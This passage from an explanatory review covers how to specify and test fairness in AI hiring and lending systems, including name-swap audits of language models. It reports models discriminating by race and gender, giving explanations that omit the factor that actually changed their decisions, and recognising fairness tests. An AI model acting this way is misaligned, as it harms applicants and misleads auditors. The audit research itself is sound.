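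Such a diagram would have helped the trainee employer. Its choice to compare only people who are qualified today depends on the belief that nobody unfairly prevented others from qualifying, which is false according to the college's records. But each supporting belief also needs checking, as Sothilingam and Yu's diagram shows. One belief in it is that differences between the groups are "due to insufficient preparation". That is true of the trainees, but the college caused the lack of preparation, so it does not support the conclusion that group B is at no systemic disadvantage.

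Ramadan and colleagues want to combine templates with a knowledge graph, a network of linked facts that software can search. A template is fixed text with blanks, so R1 might begin as "Changing only [protected attribute] changes [decision] in at most [limit] of [applications]." The graph would suggest how to fill the blanks, using general knowledge about fairness and rules for the particular field. It could also prompt an update when a law changes. A similar graph in security engineering triggers new requirements when someone finds a weakness in an encryption method.

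A second part of the plan would check designs before anyone trains a model. Ramadan and colleagues describe a loan system that sends applicants with an income above 5,000 to one model and everyone else to another. If income is a proxy for age in that setting, the check would flag the branch as a possible source of discrimination. The plan is promising because it covers several parts of a requirement at once, but it is still only a proposal. A complete template can still contain a poor choice, such as "a diploma" as the justified attribute at Duke Power.

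Standards bodies have also published documents on bias. ISO/IEC TR 24027 (2021) describes sources of bias in AI systems and ways to measure it, including demographic parity and equalized odds. As a technical report, it imposes no requirements. ISO/IEC TS 12791 (2024) covers techniques for reducing unwanted bias in models that classify people or predict numbers. IEEE 7003-2024 sets out a process in which developers identify the people a system affects, examine whether the data represent them, assess the risks and record all this in a "bias profile". These documents provide a shared vocabulary and a list of tasks for a specification, but an employer that followed all three would still have to decide whether to adopt R1, R2 or both.

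### What developers do in practice

Few teams seem to write requirements as complete as R1 and R2. For *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle*, Boufaied, Nguyen and De Souza Santos (2025) interviewed 26 people who had worked on AI projects in 23 countries, with experience ranging from six months to 18 years. Many at first confused fairness with accuracy but later discussed data quality, sensitive attributes and accountability. Interviewees handled fairness requirements inconsistently and left gaps in the documentation. They often put model performance, deadlines and missing features ahead of fairness.

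The study interviewed 26 people spread over many countries, so it can show what kinds of problem occur but not how common they are. Many of the interviewees also worked in areas such as telecommunications or computer vision, where a project may not involve decisions about people, so a lack of fairness requirements is less worrying there than in hiring. The practitioners' confusion over terms also appears in the paper itself, which at one point describes demographic parity and statistical parity as two criteria that are hard to meet together, although they are two names for the same criterion.

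Public writing shows a similar imbalance. Nguyen and colleagues took 686 passages from their 65 documents, which they had selected from 400 search results.

| Subject of the passage | Number |
|---|---|
| How to define fairness requirements | 78 |
| How to manage them during development | 202 |
| Why systems violate them | 231 |
| What harm the violations cause | 175 |

There are about three times as many passages on why systems violate fairness requirements as on what the requirements are. This is partly because the researchers ran separate queries for causes and effects. Even so, only one passage in nine helps a reader define the requirements that systems supposedly violate.

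*Team Diversity Promotes Software Fairness* (2026) reports an experiment on how teams prioritize requirements. In it, 54 software students worked in 27 randomly formed pairs on an imaginary loan system. Each pair gave 24 user stories a priority from 1 (do not implement) to 4 (high). Eight stories promoted fairness, eight threatened it and eight were neutral. One story had a loan officer flag applicants from low-income neighborhoods for extra scrutiny. The researchers compared the 13 pairs in which at least one member identified as LGBTQIA+ with the other 14.

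| Average per pair | LGBTQ-diverse pairs | Other pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Unfair stories rejected (out of 8) | 5.23 | 4.29 |
| Fair stories given top priority (out of 8) | 1.69 | 2.21 |
| Both combined | 6.92 | 6.50 |
| Clear mistakes | 2.15 | 2.29 |

The title overstates these results. The differences are small, one of them favors the other pairs, and the researchers ran no tests of statistical significance because the sample was too small. After the sessions, they also chose sexual orientation as the attribute to study because it divided the pairs almost evenly. A more interesting result is that pairs in both groups rejected, on average, nearly five of the eight unfair stories but gave top priority to only about two of the eight fair ones. If professional teams behave similarly, they will be better at dropping an obviously unfair feature than at making time for a requirement like R2, which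 takes work to meet. That would fit what the interviewees said about deadlines.

### Does a formula hide a political choice?

Some critics think that writing fairness as a formula is a mistake in itself. In *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (2019), Andrew Selbst and colleagues call it the "formalism trap". As Regoli and colleagues summarize the argument, fairness also depends on procedure, context and people's ability to contest a decision, which simple statistics can't capture. A formula can also make a political choice look technical. R2 starts the comparison at the end of school, which implies that the employer has some responsibility for what the college did but none for unequal primary schools. An engineer who copies R2 from a template may not notice this choice.

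There is good evidence for this objection. Brun and Meliou describe a lender that could meet demographic parity by approving only the tall applicants of one race and only the short ones of another. Regoli and colleagues recall that US researchers produced several statistical definitions of fair testing in the decade after the Civil Rights Act of 1964, and by the mid-1970s knew that the definitions conflicted. The work had largely stopped by the end of the 1970s, partly because nobody could agree on the principles behind it. There is little reason to think that more formulas would produce agreement now.

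The objection is a weaker argument for leaving requirements vague. "The system must treat applicants fairly" also involves a political choice, because somebody has to interpret it before the system can run. That person is usually a developer or manager, who may never write the choice down. With R2, a critic can ask why the comparison starts "at the end of school" and not earlier, or who decided that a gap of "five percentage points" was acceptable. Regoli and colleagues, who are skeptical of fairness metrics, similarly call "fair algorithms" a nearly meaningless demand until society has made the necessary choices.

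A checkable requirement doesn't have to be statistical. An employer could require that every rejected applicant receive the main reason within two weeks and be able to ask a person to review the decision. A tester can check this requirement from the records as easily as R1, and it covers some of the procedure that comparing selection rates leaves out. It can't ensure that the reviewer listens, so part of the objection remains.

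The reply also holds only if someone outside the project can see the requirement. Applicants rarely read software specifications, and they can challenge a precise limit in a confidential document no more easily than a vague one. A company could also choose a criterion that its model already meets and advertise that it passed, which Regoli and colleagues call "fairwashing". To make a challenge possible, the trainee employer would have to publish R1 and R2 with the results and the reasons for each choice. It should also explain why it rejected the alternatives, such as comparing only people who are already qualified, a test its model would have passed.

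## Testing a system against the requirement

A gap between two groups in a test may be partly due to chance. Suppose the trainee employer had only 50 applicants from each group, and its model selected 25 from group A and 19 from group B. The selection rates are 50% and 38%, the same as with 1,000 applicants per group, but the smaller sample is much weaker evidence of how the model would treat other, similar applicants.

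The standard error measures how much a gap typically varies from one sample to the next. For selection rates p_A and p_B in groups of n_A and n_B people, it is

√( p_A(1 − p_A)/n_A + p_B(1 − p_B)/n_B ).

By convention, testers call a gap statistically significant if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors, because only 5% of samples would show a gap that large if the true rates were equal.

| | 50 per group | 1,000 per group |
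|---|---|---|
| Gap | 12 points | 12 points |
| Standard error | 9.9 points | 2.2 points |
| Gap in standard errors | 1.2 | 5.4 |
| 95% interval for the gap | −7 to 31 points | 8 to 16 points |
| Ratio of selection rates | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| 95% interval for the ratio | 0.48 to 1.19 | 0.69 to 0.84 |

Both samples fail the four-fifths rule. But if the model's true selection rate were 50% for both groups, samples of 50 applicants per group would give a ratio below 0.8 about a quarter of the time, with either group behind. Even with 1,000 applicants per group, the employer can be confident that its model selects group A more often, but not that the true ratio is below 0.8.

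Small samples can also hide a real gap. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gap at the 5% significance level, a tester needs about

n = 7.85 × (p_A(1 − p_A) + p_B(1 − p_B)) / gap²

people in each group. For rates of 50% and 45%, that is about 1,560 per group. Halving the gap roughly quadruples the number.

R2, the five-point limit on the gap among people with equal aptitude, is harder to pass because it requires 95% confidence that the true gap is within the limit. With 500 apt people per group and selection rates of 80%, the margin of error is about five points, so a program with no real gap would pass only if the two groups' observed selection rates were almost identical. If the employer combined four years of hiring, the margin would fall to 2.5 points and such a program would pass about 95% of the time. The employer should either test R2 on several years of data or accept a wider limit.

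### Small and overlapping groups

*Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) proposes a procedure that changes with the amount of data. The procedure compares a group's selection rate with that of everyone else, using the numbers of people selected and rejected inside and outside the group. If each of these four counts is at least 30, the tester uses a Wald test, which divides the gap between the two rates by its standard error, as above.

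If any count is below 30, that calculation becomes unreliable and the tester uses a Bayesian method instead. The method starts by treating all possible selection rates as equally likely, updates those likelihoods with the counts, and draws many pairs of plausible rates, one for each group. If the middle 95% of the gaps between the paired rates excludes zero, the tester reports a violation. Suppose a model selects half of a large population but only one person from a group of ten. The plausible rates for that group run from about 2% to 41%, all below 50%, so the tester reports a violation. If the model selects two of the ten, the range extends to 52% and the tester reports no violation.

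Some groups are too small for any result to count as a violation. If a model rejects 90% of people overall, even a group whose members are all rejected needs at least 35 members before the test can show that the model disadvantages it. Ferrara and colleagues call the range of group sizes below such a minimum the "no-power" zone. A tester who finds no violation there should report the result as inconclusive.

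The procedure was tested on the COMPAS data and on US census data, with each dataset split at random 20 times. For one small group of defendants, a fixed limit of ten points indicated a violation in roughly half the splits, while the new test consistently found too little evidence of one. For a large group in the census data, the fixed limit missed a statistically significant gap of less than ten points.

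The procedure is clearly better than comparing a single number with a limit, but statistical significance should not replace the limit. With two million people per group, a gap of a tenth of a percentage point would be statistically significant, though few people would think it worth correcting. R2 avoids this problem by setting both a maximum gap and a level of confidence.

Data is even scarcer for intersecting groups. If the trainee employer's applicants were divided into the 40 combinations of sex, ethnicity and age band described earlier, each combination would have an average of 50 applicants. The model selects 44% of all applicants, and a tester could show that a group of 50 was disadvantaged only if the model selected about 30% of them or fewer.

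Testing many groups also produces false alarms. With 40 independent tests at the 5% level and no real disparities, a tester should expect two false alarms and has an 87% chance of at least one. Including each attribute alone and in pairs raises the number of groups to 89. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance level by the number of tests. With 40 tests, each result would have to exceed 3.2 standard errors, and each group would need about twice as many people for the same chance of detecting a gap. A tester can reduce the number of people needed by deciding in advance which combinations matter most and treating the others as leads to check on new data.

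### Themis and automated discrimination tests

R1, the 1% limit on decisions that change when only the recorded group changes, doesn't depend on how many people apply, because a tester can invent applications. Galhotra and colleagues automated this in 2017 with a tool called Themis. The user supplies the program, a list of its inputs with their permitted values, a confidence level and a margin of error. Themis then generates applications by choosing values at random, and calculates two scores:

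- For the group score, it fixes the protected attribute at each value in turn, fills in the other inputs at random, and records how often the program gives the favorable answer. The score is the difference between the highest and lowest rates.
- For the causal score, it generates an application and tries the other values of the protected attribute until the decision changes or no values remain. The score is the share of applications for which the decision changed.

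Themis keeps generating applications until the margin of error is small enough. If *p* is the share found so far, *r* the number of applications tried and *z* the multiplier for the confidence level (1.96 for 95%), the margin is

z × √( p(1 − p)/r ).

This formula gives a margin of zero if no decision has changed yet, so the tool could stop too soon, at its minimum number of applications, and report a score of zero. To verify R1's limit with 95% confidence, a tester needs about 300 random applications with no changed decisions.

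Searching every combination of attributes would take far too many tests. Themis needs fewer because adding an attribute to a set can never lower either score. Once it finds that a program's score for race exceeds the user's limit, it can skip every other set that includes race, such as race and age.

Galhotra and colleagues tested 20 versions of eight systems, trained on census or German credit data. Twelve versions were designed to avoid discrimination by race or gender. One of these, a decision tree built to be fair by gender, had a group score for gender of only 0.52%, but changing gender altered 11.27% of its decisions. Some changes favored men and others favored women, so they nearly canceled out in the group score. Changing race, which the developers had not constrained, altered 38.40% of the same model's decisions. In a model with no fairness constraint, changing race alone altered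 0.05% of decisions, but changing race, country or both could alter 98.1%, so testing one attribute at a time would have missed almost all of this effect.

Random applications can hide systemic discrimination. Themis would give invented applicants from groups A and B the same chance of having taken the preparatory course, so the trainee model's group score would be about zero, although its selection rates for real applicants differ by 12 points. Themis can also calculate its scores on applications that the user supplies, and with real applications the group score would show the 12-point difference.

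Later tools mostly kept the basic method but changed how they create the inputs. *Software Fairness: An Analysis and Survey* (Soremekun, Papadakis and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 164 publications and found that software engineers most often alter existing inputs or fill in templates, which helps keep the test cases realistic. It also found little work on intersecting attributes and barely any on text, images or audio. Since then, researchers have tested large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, by changing the names on résumés.

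### Swapping names in résumés

A name swap tests whether a language model gives the same answer to two applications that differ only in the name. Software engineers use metamorphic testing to check whether two outputs relate to each other as they should, and *Name-Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes adapting it to name bias. Good tests use many names, because a single name can also suggest an age or social class. *Bias in the Tails* (2026), for example, used 320 first names, 40 for each of eight combinations of race and gender.

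*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested 14 language models on 24,024 pairs of applications for real US job postings. The two applications in each pair were identical except that one had a name typical of Black applicants and the other a name typical of white applicants. The model had to decide whether to offer a phone screen. GPT-3.5, released in 2023, selected applicants with white names 2.12 percentage points more often than those with Black names. None of the 13 later models significantly favored white names. Nine significantly favored Black names, by between 0.37 and 3.01 points, though two of those results were not significant after a Bonferroni correction. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, showed no significant gap by race or gender.

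These are net gaps, whereas R1 counts every changed decision. GPT-3.5 gave different answers to the two applications in 1,396 pairs, or 5.8%. It chose the white name in 953 of them and the Black name in 443, and the difference accounts for the 2.12 points. The later models gave different answers in 2.3% to 15.2% of pairs. All 14 models, including those with no significant racial gap, would therefore have exceeded R1's 1% limit if the tester had used names to indicate the group. But some of these changes may be responses to particular names rather than to race. To separate the two, a tester could also swap one white name for another and compare how often the decision changes.

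Language models can also change their answers when nothing relevant has changed. In Gan, Dong and Li's *BiAxisBias* (2026), eight models judged 200 statements about stereotypes. The answer varied in 10.5% of cases on average when the researchers asked each question in three equivalent wordings, and in 6.3% when they repeated the identical question three times. A tester checking R1 on a language model should therefore also run each unedited application several times. Otherwise, a model that ignores group membership could fail because its answers vary between runs.

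#### Realistic details change the result

A test that gives a model a résumé with little context can miss bias that appears in normal use. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) first repeated a simple test that warned models not to discriminate, and found almost no bias. They then kept the warnings and added a company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. Mistral Small, an open model, went from favoring Black candidates by 2% to favoring them by 11%. When the details were about Meta, three leading commercial models developed racial gaps of 6% to 9%.

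Prompting those commercial models to write out their reasoning before deciding removed the gap, but the gap returned when the instructions were to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Across the tests, interview rates differed by up to 12%, always in favor of Black over white candidates and women over men. Deleting the diversity language from Meta's description, an obvious possible cause, made little difference.

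The models' explanations did not reveal the bias. For one model, Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés where changing the apparent race or gender had reversed the decision, and found no mention of either in the explanations. Reading a model's stated reasons is therefore a poor substitute for changing the input and comparing decisions.

Removing names would not have been enough either. When the researchers left names out and added membership of a college's alumni network, models favored candidates linked to historically Black colleges. Altering the models' internal calculations worked better. The researchers found one pattern of activity that distinguished Black from white candidates and another that distinguished men from women, and set both to a neutral midpoint for every application. This usually reduced the gap to below 1%, and always to below 2.5%. It also lowered scores on a test of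 general knowledge by between 0.1 and 3.7 percentage points.

#### Does the audit create its own result?

*FairFund-Bench* (2026) reports that earlier audits reached contradictory conclusions, even about the same models, and that these conclusions depend on how researchers design the audit. To test how much the question format mattered, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, sent 40,726 requests to five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. The models rated applicants, gave yes-or-no decisions on them and ranked them in hiring, lending and medical triage. None of the 36 planned comparisons between demographic groups remained significant after correction for the number of tests. Being listed first improved a candidate's rank by 0.11 positions, at least as much as any demographic effect measured in the rankings.

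They also checked whether their test could detect a disparity by planting disparities of known size in the triage rankings. The test measured a disparity of 0.50 as 0.48, and a disparity of 0.10 as 0.08, which was not distinguishable from zero. Anyone who reports finding no bias should include a check like this, because a test that misses planted bias would also miss real bias.

When the models ranked several applications that were identical except for the names, they gave them equal ranks every time and usually identified the task as a fairness test. Vohra and Ravikiran therefore relied on rankings of applications that also differed in quality, with each group appearing equally often at each quality level. The models seldom described these tasks as fairness tests unless the researchers suggested that they might be.

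This result is reassuring about the five models, but it doesn't contradict Karvonen and Marks, who tested older models with much more detailed instructions. An employer should test the exact model, instructions and format it plans to use.

An application can reveal a person's gender through more than their name. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) made twelve versions of each of 2,484 résumés, changing names, pronouns and descriptive words but not work history, education or skills. Five language models each played two recruiting roles. In all ten combinations of model and role, the average salary estimate was higher for the male versions, by 0.98% to 2.82%.

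Part of that gap came from words such as "understanding" for women and "technical" for men. In a smaller experiment with otherwise identical wording, the name, title and pronouns made the estimate significantly higher for men in four of eight combinations of model and role. Where their effect was detectable, they accounted for between a third and three fifths of the gap. R1 covers only the part due to the name, title and pronouns. The rest resembles the gap from the recommendation letters described earlier, because people who describe women differently can lower women's results even if the model ignores gender.

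### Evidence from outside the system

To test R2, the employer has to match the school's and the college's records to its own decisions. Editing applications can't test it, because the college's refusals happened before anyone applied to the employer. A tester should check what share of records have no match and whether it differs between groups. If women change their surnames more often than men, for example, matching by name will miss more of their records.

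To test for equal opportunity, the employer still needs evidence about the applicants the model rejected. It could offer a short paid trial to 100 randomly chosen rejected applicants from each group. On average, 20 from group A and about 10 from group B would be qualified. The employer could then estimate a true positive rate of between 74% and 87% for group A and between 71% and 91% for group B. Those ranges are too wide to verify a five-point limit, but the employer could detect a model that misses most of one group's qualified people.

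Investigators from outside the company have less information. *Bridging Research Gaps Between Academic Research and Legal Investigations of Algorithmic Discrimination* (Chien, Zink and Chen, 2025) examines 15 US enforcement actions, including lawsuits and complaints to regulators. It identifies the main problems for which investigators need better methods, including limited access to information, missing data on protected groups, and "cascading" bias, which is closely related to systemic discrimination.

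Some discriminatory rules can be detected with very little data. The US government alleged that recruiting software used by the company iTutor rejected women over 55 and men over 60. Two applications that differed only in age could have revealed such a rule. Two that differed only in sex could also have revealed it, but only if the applicants were between 55 and 60.

### When nobody recorded group membership

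Testing R2, or making any other comparison of rates, requires knowing applicants' real groups, while testing R1 does not, because the tester assigns the group. If the law allows, the employer can ask applicants to state their group voluntarily and keep the answers away from recruiters, but people who decline to answer may differ from those who respond.

The alternative is to estimate group membership, for instance from names and addresses. Mistakes in the estimates usually make a gap look smaller. Suppose an estimate is wrong for 15% of the applicants in each trainee group, and the mistakes are unrelated to who gets selected. The people labeled as group A would have a selection rate of 0.85 × 50% + 0.15 × 38% = 48.2%, and those labeled as group B a rate of 39.8%. The measured gap would shrink from 12 points to 8.4, and the ratio would rise from 0.76 to 0.83, enough to pass the four-fifths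 rule.

For two groups of equal size with a share *e* of mistakes in each,

measured gap = true gap × (1 − 2e).

A tester who knows *e* can divide 8.4 by 0.7 to recover the 12-point gap. But this correction fails if labeling mistakes are related to selection. People from group B who live in mostly group A neighborhoods may be mislabeled more often and may have gone to better schools. If the model selected 60% of the mislabeled people from group B, the measured gap would be 15 points, and the correction would raise it to 21. A tester should compare the estimated groups with the groups people say they belong to, in at least a small sample, and check whether mistakes are more common among people the model selects.

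### Searching for a less discriminatory model

If a model fails a limit on selection rates, its developers can look for an equally accurate one with a smaller gap between groups. Training usually involves some randomness, such as in which records the algorithm learns from, so repeating it can produce models that are about equally accurate but select different people.

For *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2026), Hays, Laufer and colleagues trained about 4 million models with three common methods on income, employment and mortgage data. The gap in selection rates between white people and others often varied by about 20 percentage points across models, while accuracy usually varied by less than 5. In most cases, developers could therefore have chosen a model with a much smaller gap and little loss of accuracy.

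The search could go on forever, since the next model might always be better. Hays and colleagues propose a rule for when to stop. The developer first sets the smallest expected improvement that would justify training another model. After each model, the developer multiplies an upper limit on the chance that the next one will beat the best so far by an upper limit on the size of the improvement. If the product is below the chosen minimum, the developer can stop.

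After *t* models, with *t* greater than 1, the first limit is

1 − ((t − 1)/δ + 1)^(−1/(t − 1)),

where δ is the accepted risk of being wrong. Without further assumptions, the second limit is the best gap found so far, because an improvement can at most reduce it to zero. Suppose a developer has trained 100 models, the smallest gap is 6 points and δ is 5%. The chance of an improvement is at most 7.4%, so the expected gain from another model is at most 0.074 × 6, or about 0.44 points. A developer who set the minimum at half a point can stop.

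On average, the chance that the 101st model will be the best is only about 1%. The limit is higher because it must hold even for unlucky searches and whenever the developer chooses to stop. In the experiments, the rule often extended the search by tens of models more than necessary. The actual gains were small after about 60 models in every case, and after fewer than ten in several. Each model cost about $0.00004. Commercial models train on far more data, so they would cost more and probably vary less.

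The model chosen by such a search tends to look better than it is. Suppose 100 models all had a true gap of 12 points, and developers tested each on a different sample of 1,000 people per group. By chance, the best one would appear to have a gap of about 6.5 points. Hays and colleagues assume that this luck doesn't shrink as the search continues, which seems reasonable but could be wrong in a particular case. Developers should therefore test the chosen model on new data before they announce an improvement.

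The rule can show that more training of the same kind is unlikely to help much, but not that no better model exists. The health algorithm improved when its developers predicted illness as well as cost, and retraining it to predict cost would not have produced that improvement. "Equal accuracy" also has to mean accuracy on a trustworthy outcome.

### Monitoring after release

A model can pass every test at launch and fail later even if its code does not change. The trainee model selects 80% of qualified and 20% of unqualified applicants. If the college admitted fewer people from group B and the group's base rate fell from 30% to 20%, the model would select 32% of the group instead of 38%. The ratio of selection rates would fall from 0.76 to 0.64, and the share of the group's selected applicants who are qualified would fall from 63% to 50%. Equal opportunity would still hold, so an employer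 that monitored only true positive rates would not detect the change.

If the college began admitting everyone with the aptitude, both groups would have a base rate of 50% and the gap would disappear. To interpret a change in the gap, the employer therefore needs to track the applicants' qualifications as well as the model's decisions.

Employers that rent a language model also face the risk that the provider will change or withdraw it. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) ran the same audit three times over 13 months, using 248,400 requests. Language models decided whether to invest in a startup, and the applications differed only in the founder's name and university. Of the four models in the first round, two had been retired a year later and a third was no longer available through the same service. The fourth had the same name, but its preference for founders from elite universities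 had shrunk by about a fifth. The models that replaced the others showed the same preference to different degrees.

These changes involved elite universities and investing, so their size may not carry over to protected attributes and hiring. The problem with the evidence does apply to hiring, because New York City accepts an audit of a hiring tool for up to a year, while the providers Facchini examined promised between zero and six months' notice of changes. Facchini recommends recording which model version produced each response and repeating the audit whenever the model changes.

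Comparing selection rates more often makes each test less sensitive and false alarms more likely. If the trainee employer did this every month, it would have about 83 applicants from each group, enough to reliably detect only gaps of about 22 points or more. With twelve tests a year at the 5% level, it would also have a 46% chance of at least one false alarm. It would do better to compare selection rates once a year on the combined data and rerun R1's edited applications after every change to the model or its instructions. The R1 tests can be run that often because they don't depend on new applicants.
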